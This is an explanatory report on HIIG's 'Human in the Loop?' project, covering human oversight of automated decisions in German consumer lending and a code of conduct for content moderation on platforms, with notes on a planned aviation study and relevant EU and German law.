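# HIIG's "Human in the Loop?" project: research on human oversight of automated decisions

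## What the project studies and how it defines a human in the loop

*Human in the Loop? Autonomy and Automation in Socio-technical Systems* is a research project of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. It covers automated decision systems, which are software that makes or recommends decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them or a platform deletes their posts. This software makes mistakes. It can reproduce biases in its training data, and it often misses circumstances that a person would notice. Lawmakers and companies commonly respond by adding a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the automated process and should catch its mistakes. The project studies when that person makes a difference.

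Wolfgang Schulz, a research director at HIIG, leads the project, which the foundation Stiftung Mercator is funding from October 2023 to September 2027. On the project's web page, *Human in the Loop?*, Schulz says he expects several conditions to matter, including the person's qualifications, their ability to influence the machine and the rules on liability. HIIG plans four case studies, a taxonomy (an ordered overview) of the factors that influence human decisions in human-in-the-loop systems, and recommendations on how people and machines should work together and how to apply existing EU law.

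By September 2026 HIIG had described three of the four cases. The credit study came first and closed with a public event in January 2025. The study of content moderation, the checking and removal of posts on online platforms, began in October 2024 and led to a code of conduct in 2025. The third study examines whether pilots in highly automated cockpits keep control in practice. HIIG planned the field analysis for the second half of 2025 and the recommendations from March 2026 onwards, but had listed no publication on aviation by September 2026.

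The project had not named a fourth case either. Medicine comes up in its work but is not one of the cases. Maurice Stenzel, a senior researcher on the team, published an article in the journal *Recht der Medizin* in 2026 on findings that might carry over to health care, and the project took part in a Vienna conference on AI in health care that January. The missing case matters because *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the project's report for the finance industry, says the team could make definitive statements about general factors only after finishing all the case studies.

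### Two older meanings and a broader one

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from computer science, where it refers to people who help build a system. They make a model more accurate by preparing or correcting the data it learns from, and their work may end before anyone uses the model on a real case. Regulators adopted the phrase to mean someone who steps in while the system is running. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper on the credit study, reports that the European Commission understood it as human intervention in every decision cycle and thought this was neither possible nor desirable.

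In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article on which HIIG draws heavily, Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as an individual who takes part in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They chose this definition, which is close to the regulators' one, because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they call it misleading. In their example, a lift whose task is to move up and down on request has had no human in the loop since lift operators went. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the deciding. Whether a system has a human in the loop therefore depends on where someone draws the system's boundary, and a narrow boundary leaves out the people who designed the system, chose its data or ordered its use.

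HIIG's researchers began the credit study expecting to find one employee facing one machine recommendation, but found many people whose work shaped the result. Züger and colleagues therefore propose a broader definition, which covers the roles and interactions of people in automated decision systems at any stage of the system's life, provided that they significantly affect the quality of decisions. Software that follows fixed rules also counts as such a system. The requirement of a significant effect is meant to keep the term from covering everyone involved in the process.

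The project's first definition, in HIIG's 2024 blog post *AI under supervision*, covered people who take part in order to improve a system's performance or monitor its decisions. It included a doctor who uses AI for a first assessment of X-rays and a worker who cleans the training data. The 2025 definition depends on the person's effect rather than their purpose, so a bank manager who tightens the lending rules purely to cut losses fits it much better.

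The definition is weakest in its use of the word "quality". A bank will call a credit decision good if it is legal, profitable and unlikely to end in default, but an applicant may judge it differently. Züger and colleagues add other possible standards, such as freedom from discrimination and arbitrariness, but decline to settle on a final definition because so much depends on the case. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts of a bank's decision and still disagree about who had a significant impact on its quality.

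A person can also affect a decision without having control over it. Lawyers and philosophers speak of "meaningful human control" when a person understands a system well enough, and has enough power over it, to affect the outcome. HIIG holds that any human in the loop should be able to exercise this control. According to Züger and colleagues, the person needs enough information about the task and the purpose of the system, and sufficient means of acting on it, to be able to correct its decisions at least in individual cases. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whom the HIIG team cites, put less weight on the person. They hold that a system can be under meaningful control without a human operating it if its decisions are consistent with human moral reasoning.

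### Nine reasons to put a person there

Judging whether a human in the loop is useful requires knowing what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify this, and they distinguish nine roles. To see how the roles differ, suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a woman who has just changed jobs, and the file then goes to an adviser at the branch.

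| Role | What the person is there for | What the adviser does in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | He sees that the software missed her new salary and changes the result |
| Resilience | To act as a backstop when the system fails | The software crashes, and he assesses the application by hand |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | He explains to her why the bank refused |
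| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as a person and not as a data record | He hears her out before the refusal becomes final |
| Accountability | To bear legal or moral responsibility | He signs the refusal and answers for it if she complains |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | He lets the bank tell its supervisor that a human sees every file |
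| Friction | To slow the process down | He needs a day per batch, so the bank cannot refuse thousands of people in a minute |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | He keeps his post, whether or not he improves any decision |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | He enters her details and puts the result into plain words |

One adviser can fill several of these roles at once, and the list is open-ended. HIIG proposes one addition and one extension based on its credit study. The list is useful because the roles require different powers. An adviser who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who justifies a decision needs to understand how the software reached it but doesn't need the power to alter it. A stand-in may only need to be present. Several of the roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and some can reduce it. For example, a bank that keeps advisers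 to save their jobs may get worse decisions if the advisers introduce mistakes of their own.

Most people think of human oversight in terms of its corrective role, and some evidence supports that role. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that the US state of Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent them questionnaires through mailboxes that many of them never checked, and charged those who did not reply. An audit later found that 93 percent of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Even if they do, an error rate of 44 percent is unacceptable for fraud findings.

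### How human involvement fails

Reviewers can fail for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. The most familiar failure is rubber-stamping, where a person approves the system's output without examining it. Even a conscientious bank adviser will do this with only two minutes per file. The law can also encourage rubber-stamping, because EU data protection rules restrict decisions made by software alone, and a company can try to avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer.

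Read literally, HIIG's definition excludes someone who approves everything, because that person has no impact on the quality of any decision. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include rubber-stampers, arguing that the law regularly puts people into loops without making sure that they can do the job. The HIIG team does not fully settle the matter, since Züger and colleagues also write of humans in the loop who merely rubber-stamp. The broader usage seems safer for judging real systems, because investigators need to be able to find powerless reviewers.

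Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation, can mislead even a reviewer who has plenty of time and reads every file. HIIG discusses it alongside two scandals. In the British Post Office affair, faulty software made it look as if branch managers had embezzled money, and courts convicted more than 900 people. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used an AI system with human oversight to look for benefit fraud, and wrongly demanded repayment from over 20,000 parents. Human involvement did not prevent the harm in either case, but HIIG does not separate the effects of excessive trust in the machine from those of opaque software or biased data, so the cases do not establish that automation bias caused the harm.

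Over time, people also lose skills they no longer use. A credit analyst who has spent years reviewing finished recommendations gets little practice in judging an application from scratch, which he will have to do when the system breaks down. Automation also leaves him watching for rare errors, and people are poor at staying vigilant. Crootof and colleagues add that companies often install such systems because they outperform people, and then ask people to judge how well the systems perform, a difficulty that no training can remove.

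A serious worry is that an organisation may put a person in the loop to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues use two terms from earlier research. A "liability sponge" is a person who takes on legal and moral responsibility for an outcome they could not really affect. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who does this in a way that protects the technology and its makers, as the front of a car protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

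Their starkest example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer had a new navigation system that had proved prone to errors, and its captain ran it in manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. Two helmsmen then failed to notice that steering control had passed to the wrong station, because the notice on the screen was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. No one who had developed or deployed the original faced any known consequences.

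*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways in which human-in-the-loop arrangements fail. It finds that many failures result from technical design decisions outside the human's control. It argues that lawmakers should assign responsibility according to the type of arrangement, so that the human is not made a scapegoat. HIIG's researchers similarly hold that nobody should have to assume liability without adequate means of influencing the outcome.

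### Who answers for the decision?

That principle is hard to reconcile with a definition as wide as HIIG's. In the refused loan example, managers chose the rules that the software applies, and IT staff turned them into code. The applicant entered her own income, a step where mistakes are often cited by bankers as an obstacle to getting a loan. The adviser passed on the result. Any of these people, including the applicant, may have had a significant impact on the decision and so may count as a human in the loop. The definition therefore doesn't identify who must answer to her for the refusal.

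Züger and colleagues accept that the degree of influence is open to debate. They argue that one can judge significance only within a specific process, and they see this as an advantage because anyone who applies the term has to think about who matters in that case. They suggest looking at how close a contribution is to the decision and how much the person can influence it.

In the loan case, the adviser is very close to the decision, but the experts HIIG interviewed said that advisers have practically no discretion when the software gives a clear yes or no. The managers never see the file but have far more power over what happens to it. HIIG offers no rule for weighing closeness against power. Its researchers chose whom to study in most depth mainly by closeness to the decision, and picked front-desk advisers and risk analysts, the specialists who review unclear applications.

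The definition helps to find out who influenced a decision, but it does not identify who must answer for it and should not be used to do so. Crootof and colleagues have a more suitable test for responsibility, under which a person might legitimately bear it if he or she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The adviser who cannot overturn a refusal fails this test, and so does the applicant. The managers might pass it for the rules they set, though hardly for a file they never saw. The wide definition is still useful here, because an inquiry limited to the adviser would never examine the managers' influence.

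## How people and software decide on consumer loans

HIIG's credit study covers consumer loans in Germany of up to about one million euros. Above that amount, banks commonly involve more people in the decision. Züger and colleagues first used web searches and existing research to build a rough model of who does what. They then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research and consumer organisations. They still lacked inside knowledge, so they interviewed 19 experts in 13 interviews and coded 694 passages of the transcripts by topic. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs from management and auditing to IT and customer advice. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, consumer advocates and staff of Schufa, the credit agency that German lenders usually consult.

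The team used two tools to organise this material. ARBITER, a modelling method with roots in computer science, breaks a process into people, software and interfaces and maps how they depend on each other. PESTEL analysis, a checklist from business studies, covers political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal influences. Both tools make it harder to overlook something, but neither measures how much any one influence matters.

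The sample included only 19 experts. At least four worked for one bank, HypoVereinsbank, and another four for Schufa. In their practice report, Züger and colleagues warn that their findings cover only a small part of a complex industry and that other lenders may work differently. Their information about the banks' work also comes mostly from people describing their own jobs. The team did not watch anyone decide a case or compare the accounts with loan files.

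### From the application to the traffic light

A customer applies online, at a branch or through an independent adviser. The bank's software combines the bank's own records of the customer's income, spending and account history with a credit score from Schufa. The score reflects missed payments, credit cards and current loans, and is based partly on data from other companies such as mobile phone providers. The software applies the bank's rules to this information, rates the applicant and shows the adviser a traffic light. Green means the software recommends granting the loan, and red means it recommends refusing it. Yellow means it has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst.

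| Person | Green or red light | Yellow light |
|---|---|---|
| Front-desk adviser | Has practically no discretion, but can flag a refusal as an exception or start a manual process | Can add a recommendation, which does not bind the analyst |
| Risk analyst | Does not normally see the case | Decides, and may depart from the rating |
| Manager | Sets the rules that produce the result | Sets the rules that send the case to an analyst |

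Advisers can look up the credit score behind the light, but the software doesn't show it unprompted, and the experts said advisers rarely look. Analysts, by contrast, see everything the bank knows about the applicant and usually decide only one or two cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible. They can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. This freedom may be shrinking, since one expert told the team that supervisors increasingly prefer automated processes to human discretion.

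Züger and colleagues report that the software follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning. But BaFin, the German financial supervisor, found in *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) that automated lending decisions typically rely on logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome such as default by weighting an applicant's characteristics. The weights come from past loans, so BaFin counts the method as machine learning. Both accounts could be right if a bank calculates its rating by regression and then uses fixed rules to turn the rating into a colour. HIIG's description of the software rests on what its interviewees said, so it may not hold for the whole industry.

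BaFin also found that some banks grant instalment loans fully automatically, and that in most cases no employee is involved unless the customer is new. Part of the market that HIIG set out to describe therefore involves neither the adviser nor the analyst.

### What a yellow light can catch

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. The software marks 700 green, 200 red and 100 yellow, and sends the yellow ones, which it can't clearly decide, to an analyst. At one or two cases a day, the analyst would need 50 to 100 working days to review the yellow applications, compared with 500 to 1,000 for all of them. Escalating only the yellow applications saves nine tenths of that work and leaves time to review them carefully.

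Now suppose that 14 of the 700 green applicants will default and that 10 of the 200 red applicants would have repaid. The software classified all 24 with high confidence, and escalation sends analysts only the low-confidence cases, so even a very good analyst would not catch these errors that way.

The bank will find out about the 14 defaults when the payments stop, but not about the 10 wrong refusals, because someone who never got a loan has no repayment record. Züger and colleagues point out that banks in general can check only the loans they have granted, so nothing corrects a rule that wrongly treats some kinds of applicant as too risky. A bank that judges its rules by the default rate could keep such a rule for years and think it was working well.

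The bank in the example could send 20 randomly chosen red cases to its analysts. That would take another 10 to 20 working days and would, on average, include one of the 10 people wrongly refused. Even then, the bank would have to lend to the people its analysts thought would repay before it learned whether the analysts were right.

### Cases that do not fit the form

A red case can also reach a person if an adviser notices circumstances that the form cannot represent and starts a manual process. One adviser described parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He had not expected the bank to agree, but a colleague found the case reasonable and told him to process it by hand. He also described a couple in which the man had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension was due to start in ten months and the severance pay would easily cover the gap, but the software classified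 him as having no income.

Züger and colleagues use such cases to propose a new role, "special case handling". A person in this role can recognise when a case lies beyond what the software can process and has a mandate to handle it differently. The mandate distinguishes the adviser from an employee who quietly enters false data to get the right result. The role overlaps with Crootof and colleagues' corrective role, which already covers unusual circumstances, but HIIG's version also lets the person bypass the software altogether.

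The team also wants to widen the resilience role beyond system failures to include the planned handover that occurs when the software reaches the limit of what it can judge and the light turns yellow. A yellow light brings in an analyst automatically, whereas the manual process depends on an adviser noticing something or a customer insisting. The manual process can correct some of the software's confident errors, but only for people whose problem someone recognises.

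Human discretion can also hurt applicants. The adviser who described the parents and the couple said that when he presented a customer whose figures looked fine, a colleague in the credit department would often refuse because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher told the team about a bank representative who had said at a conference that the bank turns down even consumer loans if the employee has a bad gut feeling. A bank that refuses these customers never learns whether the prejudice or the gut feeling was justified.

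The evidence for the special-case role is weaker than the academic paper suggests. The paper says that advisers mentioned manual processing in several interviews, but it illustrates the point with quotations from an "internal banking expert" and a "business customer advisor". In the practice report, Züger and colleagues attribute the parental leave, severance and sector stories to the same business-customer adviser at HypoVereinsbank. The parents wanted a home loan, and BaFin found no full automation in home lending because employees still check the data and the value of the property. The customer in the risky sector was probably a business. These stories don't show that someone applying online for a small instalment loan can count on the same flexibility.

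That applicant may have nobody to ask. The same adviser complained that many online forms have no free text field, so customers cannot explain anything outside the set questions. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only people who interact with the software, making them the humans in the loop. They would carry much of the responsibility for a correct decision without knowing the bank's rules or being able to change the result.

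### Do the people improve the decisions?

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a blog post about the study, concludes that combining human judgement with automated processing creates real added value. The study cannot show this, because the researchers did not measure the quality of decisions or compare banks that use advisers and analysts with fully automated lending. Züger and colleagues are more careful in the academic paper. They say that people are not always the better solution and call for comparisons with other designs on measures beyond default rates.

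US evidence on whether automation makes lending fairer is mixed. *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) cites a US study in which African American and Latin American applicants were refused less often when they applied digitally than when they applied in person. It also describes lending software that used high-school graduation as a proxy for future income growth, which led to more refusals or higher interest rates for the same groups. We can't predict from either result how German banks would do, but together they show that adding a person can make lending either more or less fair.

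### What influences advisers and analysts

Züger and colleagues distinguish determinants, which fix a decision directly, from influencing factors, which affect it indirectly. An applicant's income is a determinant because the bank's rules give it a defined weight. The adviser's bonus scheme is an influencing factor because it may change how hard he tries to get a loan approved. The team sorts the influencing factors into three levels.

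| Level | Influencing factors |
|---|---|
| External | Conditions such as the shortage of skilled staff, the perceived need to automate, the bank's business aims and organisation, and the law |
| People | Personal contact with applicants (advisers only); decision latitude (analysts only); understanding of the software; incentives; error culture; experience and routine; understanding of one's own role and profession |
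| Technology | Data; transparency and interface design; supervision of the software; its architecture; special cases and escalation; complexity of the decision; handling of the software's errors |

Decision latitude is an analyst's freedom to reassess a case instead of following the rating. HIIG's team does not think more latitude always helps, because an analyst can use it to reject a whole sector, as one colleague did. The team wants banks to decide deliberately how much latitude an analyst needs for the task.

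People use this freedom badly if they misunderstand the software. Some staff who worked with it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. One adviser said he wasn't sure, but that it was probably AI. Given BaFin's broad definition of machine learning, he may have been less wrong than HIIG suggests. The bigger problem is that he didn't know, because an adviser who believes the software has learned from thousands of similar customers may trust that it allows for parental leave when nobody wrote a rule for it.

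Bonuses tied to loan volume give bank employees a reason to take risks, while being judged by the accuracy of their forecasts gives them a reason to be cautious. Neither scheme rewards them for protecting the customer. A debt counsellor told the team about a bank adviser who had urged a client to get advice on insolvency, while admitting that she was not really allowed to say so. A new German law addresses part of this problem. According to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026), a law firm's summary, the pay of staff who grant loans must not work against the borrower's best interests. The law also extends the qualification requirements for staff who handle property loans to those who handle ordinary consumer loans.

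Error culture covers what a bank regards as a mistake and what happens to the person who makes one. Staff who fear serious consequences may check a case for longer, but they may also be less willing to go against the software's recommendation. The problem is worse because the bank has no repayment data on applicants it refuses, so it sees an analyst's mistake when an approved loan defaults but not when a reliable borrower is turned away. Unless the bank looks for wrong refusals, refusing is safer for the analyst.

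The number of applications escalated to analysts depends on how wide managers make the yellow range. If the bank in the invented example widened it to 200 applications, it would need 100 to 200 analyst days instead of 50 to 100. A bank that struggles to hire analysts will be tempted to narrow the range, and more doubtful cases will then turn green or red without anyone looking at them. The factors affect one another in this way, but HIIG's study does not identify which have the largest effects. For now, the list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular bank.

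### Recommendations and the new German law

Züger and colleagues make four recommendations for designing such systems. People who take part in decisions should understand the whole process, and the team suggests appointing someone to oversee it and share that knowledge. The people affected should understand it too, including which criteria counted in their own case. Software should be able to ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Organisations should allow exceptions to the automated process for unusual cases. The lack of measured results weakens the last two recommendations most, because they come from practices that the team thought worked well in lending. The case for explaining the process is stronger, because the interviews directly revealed confusion about it.

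In the practice report, Züger and colleagues also proposed that lawmakers extend Germany's General Equal Treatment Act to consumer credit. The Act bans discrimination on grounds such as age, sex and disability in everyday mass transactions, where it hardly matters who the customer is. Lenders nearly always assess the individual customer, so on the prevailing reading most loans fall outside this ban, although some lawyers disagree. Only the ban on racist and ethnic discrimination applies more widely. Under the proposal, refused applicants could rely on the Act's easier rules of proof and get support from anti-discrimination associations, which would give banks a reason to examine their own systems.

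The European Union had already required a ban in its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Article 6 forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants for consumer credit because of their nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ explain that a bank may consider that an applicant's income will fall when she retires, but may not reject her for her age without looking at her expected income. The directive does not cover home loans, so it would not have helped the parents in HIIG's example.

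Germany has now put the directive into national law, but not in the way HIIG proposed. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The government's bill placed the ban in the Introductory Act to the Civil Code instead of the General Equal Treatment Act, and parliament left that part unchanged. Banks that break the ban risk fines and claims for damages. Damar-Blanken, whom HIIG also interviewed, and Yücedağ point out that the general law of damages presumes that the bank was at fault. But an applicant normally has to prove the discrimination first, which HIIG wanted to make easier. Courts might apply the easier rules of proof from the General Equal Treatment Act, but the ban is too recent for anyone to know whether they will.

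Under the Bundestag's text of the same law, a credit score may not use a person's age, sex, name or address, or the payments into and out of their bank account. *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), an assessment by the Hamburg research institute iff, presents these as rules for credit agencies. The law's text also mentions scores used to decide whether to enter into a contract, so it may affect banks' use of account histories in their own ratings.

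Removing a characteristic from the data does not remove its influence, because income and assets differ between groups. BaFin found only a few rating procedures that discriminated, for example by sex, and says banks have since revised them. But it accepts that such correlations will never disappear entirely. Banks can look for remaining effects by comparing approval rates for men and women, or for younger and older applicants. This check includes refused applicants and needs no repayment data, but it can miss discrimination against an individual.

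## Content moderation, aviation and medicine

A bank analyst who reviews unclear loan applications usually decides one or two cases a day. According to Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which draws on earlier research and workshops with 33 people in the field, a typical outsourced content moderator reviews hundreds of posts a day and has only seconds for each. HIIG's second case study therefore looks at humans in the loop who have far less time to think.

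### How platforms divide the work

Software does much of the preliminary work. It looks for patterns in text, images and videos or compares them with databases, sorts posts into categories and takes some steps automatically. Unclear or sensitive posts go to people, as Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn explain in *Inside content moderation*, a HIIG blog post. Other software ranks what stays online, so a post that passes moderation may still reach almost nobody.

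The software has trouble with context. Stenzel and colleagues give the example of the OK hand sign, which expresses approval in the United States but is an insult in Brazil. People misread context too, but a moderator who knows the country is more likely to get it right.

In theory, this division of labour gives moderators more time for difficult posts. It also leaves them with posts that are often the most complex and distressing. Platforms outsource much of this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where moderators have insecure jobs, while the guidelines and algorithms come largely from the Global North. Blackwell adds that moderators earn low wages and must memorise complicated policies that often change. Moderators in these conditions may rubber-stamp the software's suggestions, even if they understand the local context well.

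Some evidence suggests that moderators still improve the results. In a 2020 impact assessment, the European Commission noted that wrongful removals and user appeals rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators available and so relied more on software. The pandemic also changed what people posted, so the shortage of moderators may not explain the whole increase.

### What EU law asks of the people

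The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users a right to complain when a platform removes their post. Under Article 20, platforms may not decide these complaints by software alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Platforms must also give reasons for restricting a post and disclose any use of automation. They send these statements to a public database, where researchers can count automated decisions, but the counts don't show how long a moderator spent on a decision.

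In *Better Together*, Stenzel and Kettemann (2026) argue that the DSA fails to recognise how people and machines produce moderation decisions together. They criticise narrow human-in-the-loop approaches and propose a code of conduct to govern the interaction. The DSA does require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how many moderators they have for each EU language and what training and support they get. The criticism is more convincing when applied to how moderators do their work, because the law does not specify how long they should have for a decision or what the software should show them.

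### How HIIG wrote its code

HIIG responded with a code of conduct, which Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues (2025) published as *Strengthening Trust* in November. According to HIIG, the field analysis ran from January to April 2025. HIIG also held expert rounds on 2 April, 8 May and 10 June. Kettemann and colleagues say academics, campaign groups, German platforms, German branches of very large platforms and members of the Bundestag took part.

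The code's acknowledgements name 16 experts. Three work for platforms, either the question-and-answer site gutefrage.net or the neighbourhood network nebenan.de. Most of the others come from universities, research institutes or organisations such as HateAid, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International. None of the 16 is from a very large platform, a moderation contractor or the Bundestag. Some participants may have preferred to stay anonymous, but readers cannot tell which large platforms took part or what they agreed to.

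The code does not report the results of the field analysis either. It does not give the number of interviews or link its rules to particular observations, so it is harder to check than the credit study. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) later identified 14 factors that influence meaningful human involvement in moderation. It is a literature review, so it adds a research basis for judging moderation systems but does not replace the missing field results. HIIG also planned to publish a book with moderators' first-hand accounts in summer 2026, but the book was not on its publication list that September.

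### The ten principles

| Principle | What it asks of a platform |
|---|---|
| 1. Degree of automation | Weigh social and political conditions as well as technical ones when deciding how much to automate |
| 2. Responsible delegation | Give software only the tasks it can perform reliably, and have people review critical decisions |
| 3. Emergency intervention | Make it possible for people to interrupt automated systems at any time |
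| 4. Suspension for complexity | Pass culturally, ethically or legally complex posts to people |
| 5. Interface design and psychological support | Build tools that reduce moderators' stress, and provide professional help |
| 6. Data protection and context | Collect information about a post's context only if the decision requires it |
| 7. Fairness and nondiscrimination | Check moderation and recommendation software for bias, and publish error rates by group |
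| 8. Training | Prepare moderators for the work, supervise them and pay them appropriately |
| 9. Feedback | Let moderators correct the software and let users appeal |
| 10. Transparency | Disclose how the systems work and explain individual decisions |

Under the delegation principle, how much a platform may automate depends on how strong its controls are. Before a platform hands a task to software, independent audits should show that the software's error rate is very low, and the platform should have a way to pass special cases to people. If a post may be criminal, for example because it threatens violence or incites hatred, the software can flag it but a person has to make the final decision. Kettemann and colleagues don't define a "very low" error rate, so each platform could choose its own standard.

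Read literally, this rule would require someone to confirm every copy of a known child abuse image, even though software can recognise copies by comparing them with a database. That conflicts with the code's aim of sparing moderators unnecessary repetition, so an exception for exact matches would make sense.

The emergency override applies to whole systems. Suppose an update to a hate speech filter makes it delete news reports about a war. A moderator notices, a safety team stops the filter, and the platform records who intervened and why. An external body can later review the intervention. Posts keep arriving while the filter is off, so the platform needs spare moderators or must accept more harmful material getting through. The code lets platforms decide who may use the override, and a contractor's employee might only be able to report the problem.

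Complexity indicators apply to single posts and include irony, regional idioms, religious symbols, topics that strongly affect marginalised groups, and political contexts such as elections or war. If the software detects one, it must stop and pass the post to a person. Posts with several indicators get priority and a closer review. The list should be public, and users, moderators and civil society groups can propose additions.

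The principle on interfaces concerns moderators' welfare. Their tools should blur distressing images at first, let them close a preview immediately and allow them to take breaks. Platforms should also offer professional psychological support and may not ration it by daily quotas. All this applies to contractors' staff as well. Under the training principle, the organisation remains responsible for fair and functioning systems however well it trains its moderators, which should make it harder to scapegoat them.

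### One speech through the escalation

In May 2023, during a political crisis, a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the "hanging" of public officials, including himself. A news outlet posted the video on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possibly inciting violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another did not. Meta's policy experts decided it could stay up, and the Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, agreed.

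Under HIIG's code, the software would flag the call for hanging but could not delete the video, because a threat of violence may be criminal. It should also detect the political crisis and the ambiguous language. With two indicators, the video would move up the queue and go to a moderator who knows the language and the country's politics. That moderator could see that the man is probably not planning an execution, since he includes himself among those to be hanged. If in doubt, the moderator could ask an expert group. The platform would explain its decision, let the outlet appeal a removal, and use the result to improve the software.

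Meta's actual process was similar, moving from software to reviewers to experts. The code would mainly add a public list of triggers, a duty to find suitably qualified moderators and clearer records. Better-qualified moderators might have disagreed less, but even under the code, two of them could interpret the same speech differently.

It also doesn't say whether a post stays visible while it waits. If it does, thousands of people may share a real threat before anyone reviews it. If the platform hides the post, a legitimate political speech may stay hidden until the crisis or election is over. A platform would need a rule for this, probably a different one for an urgent threat than for an ironic remark.

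### Can people keep up, and can software tell when to ask them?

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 are ambiguous. Its software flags 70,000 of these as ambiguous and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9.9 million. Moderators then receive 169,000 posts, more than half of them false alarms. The platform needs about 3,500 moderators working eight hours a day without a break if each post takes ten minutes to review, or about 180 if each takes 30 seconds.

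Both platforms could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every escalated post. The code calls for staffing standards and closer review of posts with several indicators, but sets no minimum time for a decision. A platform could therefore meet the demand for human review with the same kind of hurried work that the code is supposed to improve.

Capacity depends partly on money. Blackwell notes that Meta reports 40,000 people working on safety and security, and concludes that the industry chronically underinvests in user safety because its business incentives favor other priorities. A platform can also shorten the queue by searching for fewer violations. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would significantly reduce automated detection.

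According to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024), human review of every contested decision is neither practical nor desirable. On this view, a quick glance from a badly paid worker on the other side of the world does little for a user's dignity, and human review is mainly useful for correcting errors and bias and for explaining decisions. Carefully reviewing a sample might correct errors and bias better than a hurried look at everything, but it would not help a user outside the sample whose post the platform had wrongly deleted. HIIG's code requires human review of all appeals, citing Article 20, although the Article mentions only supervision by qualified staff and decisions not based solely on automation.

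The other 30,000 ambiguous posts in the example never reach a moderator by this route. Software that classifies a sarcastic remark as literal may not flag it for review, just as lending software can assign high confidence to a wrong assessment of an applicant. A program can detect that a post mentions an election without detecting the joke in it, so escalation by topic should work better than escalation by irony, though with more false alarms.

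Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may narrow this gap. Kettemann and colleagues suggest using them to direct critical cases to suitable moderators. But CyberWell, an advocacy group, lists the need to interpret context among the persistent problems relevant to these models in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*.

To find missed cases, the code also proposes random checks of what platforms delegate to software, and users can point out irony or activism when they report a post or appeal. Moderation has an advantage over lending here, because a platform that keeps a deleted post can show it to another moderator. Random checks could therefore give a fair estimate of how often the software misses complexity, if reviewers have enough time and roughly agree on what counts as complex.

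### A voluntary code without known signatories

Kettemann presented the code on 10 November 2025 to a working group of the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the DSA. He says in *New Code of Conduct for Human-Machine Decision-Making Processes in Content Moderation*, an announcement by the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, that standards based on research and consensus are on their way to becoming the benchmark for platform regulation across Europe. Neither the announcement nor HIIG's project page as of September 2026 names a platform that has adopted the code.

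Kettemann and colleagues write that they developed HIIG's code "in line with Article 45 DSA". This describes how they worked and does not mean that the EU has recognised the code. Under Article 45, the Commission and the Board must encourage voluntary codes at EU level, assess whether they serve the law's aims, monitor them, and try to ensure that they include performance indicators. HIIG's code mostly leaves platforms to develop such indicators themselves, so it would need more work before it could serve as an Article 45 code.

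Kettemann compares the code with the EU's code on disinformation, which he considers a success. Some large platforms have signed the disinformation code, and the Commission and the Board endorsed it as a DSA code in February 2025. Very large platforms that sign a DSA code must have independent auditors check whether they keep their commitments. Signing is still voluntary, and Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023.

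Platforms face no fines merely for ignoring HIIG's code, but they must still comply with the DSA. Regulators could use the code as a list of questions when they examine a platform's moderation. For now, the code is a research institute's proposal, and there are no results from a platform that has tried it.

### Pilots in automated cockpits

In its aviation study, HIIG is examining whether pilots really keep control, who bears responsibility, how trust in the systems develops, and what human judgement contributes when technology or people reach their limits. HIIG scheduled literature research from March 2025 and discussions with experts from August, alongside the fieldwork, but has not yet listed any findings.

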